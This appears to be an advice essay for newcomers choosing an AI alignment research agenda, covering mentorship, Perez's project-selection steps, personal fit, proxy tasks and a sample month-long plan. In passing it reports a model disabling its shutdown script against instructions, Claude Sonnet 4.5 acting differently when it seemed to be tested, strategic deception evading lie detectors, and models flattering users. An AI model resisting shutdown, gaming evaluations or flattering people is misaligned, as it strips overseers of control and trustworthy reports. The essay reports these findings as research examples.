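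Ngo also has some sympathy for the other side. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post about pragmatic interpretability, he worried that the next generation of safety researchers might give up on a fundamental understanding of intelligence "before they even know what they've given up on". Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work, and that many people think such work can substantially reduce the risk.

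Much of this dispute depends on whether alignment is short of good ideas or of people to carry them out. A commenter on Ethan Perez's 2024 interview, *How I select alignment research projects*, objected that his method amounts to doing what is quick and easy while listening to what other people talk about. The commenter thought this would reliably produce publications, but that somebody else would have done the work anyway. Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that they disagreed partly about whether ideas or people are scarce. He thinks some promising agendas have so few people that one fast, capable team could double the good work on them. He also accepted that his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are unpromising.

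A newcomer can't settle that question, but they can compare the consequences of being wrong. After three months with a good mentor on a poor agenda, they would still know how to run experiments and how one experienced researcher thinks. Perez has seen people learn a great deal from researchers with strong, controversial views, and others have worked with Perez himself, disagreed with him, and pursued a different direction. After three months alone on a very hard problem, a newcomer may not be able to tell whether they have made any progress. This favours having a mentor for a first project of a few months, but it is a much weaker argument for accepting a supervisor's agenda for a whole doctorate.

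Neither side has much evidence. tsvibt says that the advice is not the consensus, comes without evidence or justification, and reflects mentoring whose success is unknown. Nanda and Perez have seen many newcomers improve under supervision but have seen less of people who worked alone, so they can't easily compare the two. *My suggestions on beginner steps in AI alignment* notes that opinions also differ on who needs a detailed view of their own. A field may need both people who have such a view and people who don't, but that doesn't settle whether a particular newcomer should develop one.

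### How Perez selects a project

Perez starts in one of two ways. Working top-down, he picks a problem and looks for an approach. Working bottom-up, he notices that something seems to work or looks interesting, and finds out what it might be useful for as he goes. Many of his projects mix the two. In his work on making models resist attacks, for example, he chose the problem for its importance but let early results decide the method. After that, the procedure is roughly this:

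1. **Run a quick experiment.** It should take a day or less, and sometimes a few messages to a model are enough. A concrete result makes it easier to ask other people whether the direction matters.
2. **Look for earlier work.** A day of critical reading is often enough to find out whether much of it is relevant. If another group is working on something similar, a 30-minute conversation will usually show that its angle is different. If it isn't, Perez would join them or leave the problem to them.
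3. **Write two pages.** They cover the problem, the motivation, a possible solution and the planned experiments. Perez sends them to people whose views on AI safety he respects and to people who know how hard the experiments would be. The most useful comment at this stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded.
4. **Check how long feedback takes.** An experiment that runs for more than a day is a bad sign, because the researcher can't start it in the evening and have results the next morning. Needing a month of preparation before the first result is worse. Perez makes exceptions for outstanding ideas, and thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback may have been one.
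5. **Keep an alternative in mind.** The projects that waste the most time are often those making some progress, but too slowly. Someone in the middle of one can always see that another week would help. They should ask whether it would help more than a week on their next-best project.

Perez thinks the purely bottom-up approach works less well for beginners unless a mentor supplies a well-motivated direction. He also advises them against splitting their time between projects, because keeping up with each project's code, papers and meetings takes many hours a week. He roughly estimates that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project contributes almost nothing, and one who spends 30 contributes about ten hours' worth of work. Beginners can still learn about alternatives by talking to people, and can pause the main project for a week to test one.

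Perez's advice conflicts slightly with the editors' wish for readers to know the critiques. He has seen many junior researchers spend a month reading about alignment, find a strong criticism of every idea, and lose their motivation. He would like more of them to try something plausible and improve its direction as they work. Reading one good critique of each agenda may be a sensible compromise, since it shows what an experiment needs to address.

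### Personal fit and comparative advantage

Ngo thinks people should choose how to work on AI safety mainly by personal fit, meaning what they are really good at and really enjoy. For most pairs of jobs in the field, Ngo expects a person's impact to depend far more on whether the fit is great or mediocre than on any other difference between the jobs.

To find their fit, newcomers should start with practical work that gives fast feedback and see how quickly they improve. With more experience, they may feel puzzled that everyone else is missing the point or doing something badly. Ngo takes this feeling as a sign of unusual ability, because people tend to regard their own abilities as normal. A few top researchers told Ngo that they had never felt this way, so not feeling it doesn't mean much. People who are good at work they don't enjoy should continue until even a string of successes doesn't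 excite them.

A recent graduate asked Nanda whether choosing an agenda should take hours, days or weeks. Nanda suggested learning some of the basics and mentioned that many applicants to the MATS stream Nanda runs try a small project over a weekend. Nanda expects such a project to teach people more about whether they want to do interpretability than a lot of reading would. It would help less with deciding which agenda has the best theory of change.

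Enjoying an experiment is not evidence that the agenda will reduce risk, and Ngo gives no data for the claim that fit matters more than other differences. Fit is probably most useful for choosing among agendas already judged important.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends choosing problems by comparative advantage, which depends on other people's skills as well as your own. Someone may be excellent at training sparse autoencoders and love the work, but add little if many others are just as good. The team's main example is the Anthropic project that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave less as if it were being tested. Better test data might normally have solved the problem. However, the model could recognise text written by language models, which ruled out most easy ways of making realistic tests, so people used to changing a model's internal activity had a tool that others lacked.

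A newcomer is unlikely to have a comparative advantage in research skill but may have one from an earlier career, such as knowing how attackers break into computer systems. Timing can help too. Perez encourages collaborators to explore each new generation of models that is clearly more capable, because it raises many easy questions nobody has looked at yet.

### Testing progress on a proxy task

Research can feel productive without getting closer to its goal. To guard against this, the Google DeepMind team starts with a theory of change, then chooses a "North Star", a smaller goal that would bring the larger one closer. It then chooses a proxy task that stands in for the North Star on current models.

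Two MATS fellows supervised by the team followed these steps. Their theory of change was that better control over fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, would make models safer. One obstacle is that training data can contain a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in training. Their North Star was controlling what a model learns despite such a cue. For the proxy task, they used data in which every example contained the cue, and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. The task let them see that several methods failed before they found one that worked, removing the unwanted concepts from the model's internal activity during training.

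To check a proxy task, the team asks whether success would convince them that they were closer to the North Star. A lie detector might do very well on a test by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. Researchers need to keep looking for such gaps.

Another of the team's projects is closer to what a newcomer could do alone. A model was solving maths problems on a computer and learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and they needed no access to its internals. The explanation may not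 hold for every model, since the research group Palisade found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change.

The team also advises people to set a time limit before exploring something out of curiosity. If time runs out before they have a proxy task, they can extend the exploration once, with a new limit.

Jack Lindsey, whose team does interpretability research at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. People on one of Lindsey's projects spent a month or two asking what a model's "assistant" character is, without a clear goal, before they found a pattern in its internal activity that they could test. The Google DeepMind team thinks this approach suits researchers with excellent judgement and early access to new models, and expects that many readers have neither. Its own advice to use proxy tasks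 draws on what went well and badly in many of its projects, but Lindsey's results show that such tasks aren't the only way to succeed.

### What can a newcomer now test alone?

AI assistants have made small experiments much easier to run. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that anyone trying to enter a field without using language models was making a mistake, because the models are so good at lowering the barriers to entry. Nanda also saw a striking improvement in MATS fellows over about six months and attributed a good part of it to better models for writing code. This is one supervisor's impression, and the fellows may have differed in other ways.

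Nanda suggests giving the model the full paper or the source code, then explaining a technique in one's own words and asking what is wrong with the explanation. Models tend to flatter users, so Nanda recommends pretending somebody else wrote the explanation. A model can also search for earlier work, which makes a beginner less likely to spend weeks repeating a known result.

Nanda wrote this in September 2025 and expected it to go out of date fast. Models can now complete much longer programming tasks, so a newcomer who codes slowly can test ideas that would once have needed a more experienced partner. Inexperience at coding is therefore less of an obstacle than it was for Perez, who remembers that experiments took him a lot of effort early on because he was still learning to code, which made it harder to compare directions.

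It is still easy to get a wrong answer quickly. One of Nanda's exercises shows how to check for this:

- Ask a model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
- Run them through GPT-2 Small, an old model that is small enough to study easily, and record its internal activity partway through.
- Subtract the average activity for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones.
- Add the difference to the model's activity while it writes, and ask another model to rate how happy the text sounds.

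An assistant could probably write all the code in minutes, but the beginner still needs to know whether the rise in happiness ratings means what it seems to. They could add a random change of the same size and see whether the ratings rise just as much. They should also read some of the text, in case the rater is giving high scores to nonsense. Assistants can help plan such checks, but someone who doesn't understand the experiment will struggle to tell whether they are good enough.

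### A month with three agendas

The example plan below is based on the advice above. It assumes 20 working days and a shortlist of weak-to-strong generalization, pragmatic interpretability and debate.

| Days | What to do | Advice it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a page on which dangers from AI seem most serious and what would have to be solved | *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* |
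| 2–4 | Read one paper and one critique for each agenda | Arb Research |
| 5 | Write to one current and one former researcher on each agenda | Arb Research for current researchers; the former ones are this illustration's addition |
| 6–14 | Reproduce one small result for each agenda, with three days for each | Nanda, who suggests projects of one to five days |
| 15–17 | Talk to those who replied, and write two pages on the most promising project | Perez |
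| 18–20 | Get comments on the two pages, compare the alternatives and decide | Perez |

The reading should take about a day per agenda. The review lists no critique for pragmatic interpretability, but Ngo's comments on the Google DeepMind post are a good substitute. At the end of each day, the reader writes down the best argument for the agenda and the objection they found hardest to answer.

For the interpretability reproduction, the reader could do the happiness exercise. For weak-to-strong generalization, the reader could train a small model to answer questions, use its imperfect answers to train a larger one, and see whether the larger model does better than the smaller one. For debate, the reader could have two copies of a model argue for different answers while a weaker model judges, then check whether the judge picks the right answer more often than it does without the debate. None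 of these would be new research, but Nanda tells beginners not to worry about novelty in such projects, and to spend at least an hour afterwards on what went wrong and what they would change.

People who have left an agenda can explain problems that its current researchers have reasons to play down. The reader could find them by checking who wrote the agenda's older papers and now works on something else. The review's graveyard sections also help, but they need checking. *Appendices to the live agendas*, published with the 2023 edition, includes debate among the ideas that seem to be dead and notes that it now goes by other names. The 2025 edition has an active entry for it. The reader could therefore first ask a former researcher whether the work stopped, changed its name or just lost its funding, and then ask which result would have persuaded them to stay. Former researchers have their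 own biases, and someone who left after a bad experience with a supervisor may know little about whether the agenda works.

When choosing an agenda, readers can ask which work they wanted to continue, whether they can answer the main objection, and whether the people who read the two pages thought success would matter. These questions are more useful than asking which reproduction went best, because a three-day failure may be due to a programming mistake and the happiness exercise is much easier than the other two.

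These questions may favour different agendas. Suppose the reader kept improving the debate experiment after the three days ended, but the only person willing to supervise them works on interpretability. Ngo's emphasis on fit favours debate, while Nanda's emphasis on mentors favours interpretability. If the interpretability project lasts three months, the reader could accept it and set a date near the end to reread the page from day 1. If it is a four-year doctorate, they would do better to spend another month looking for a debate supervisor.
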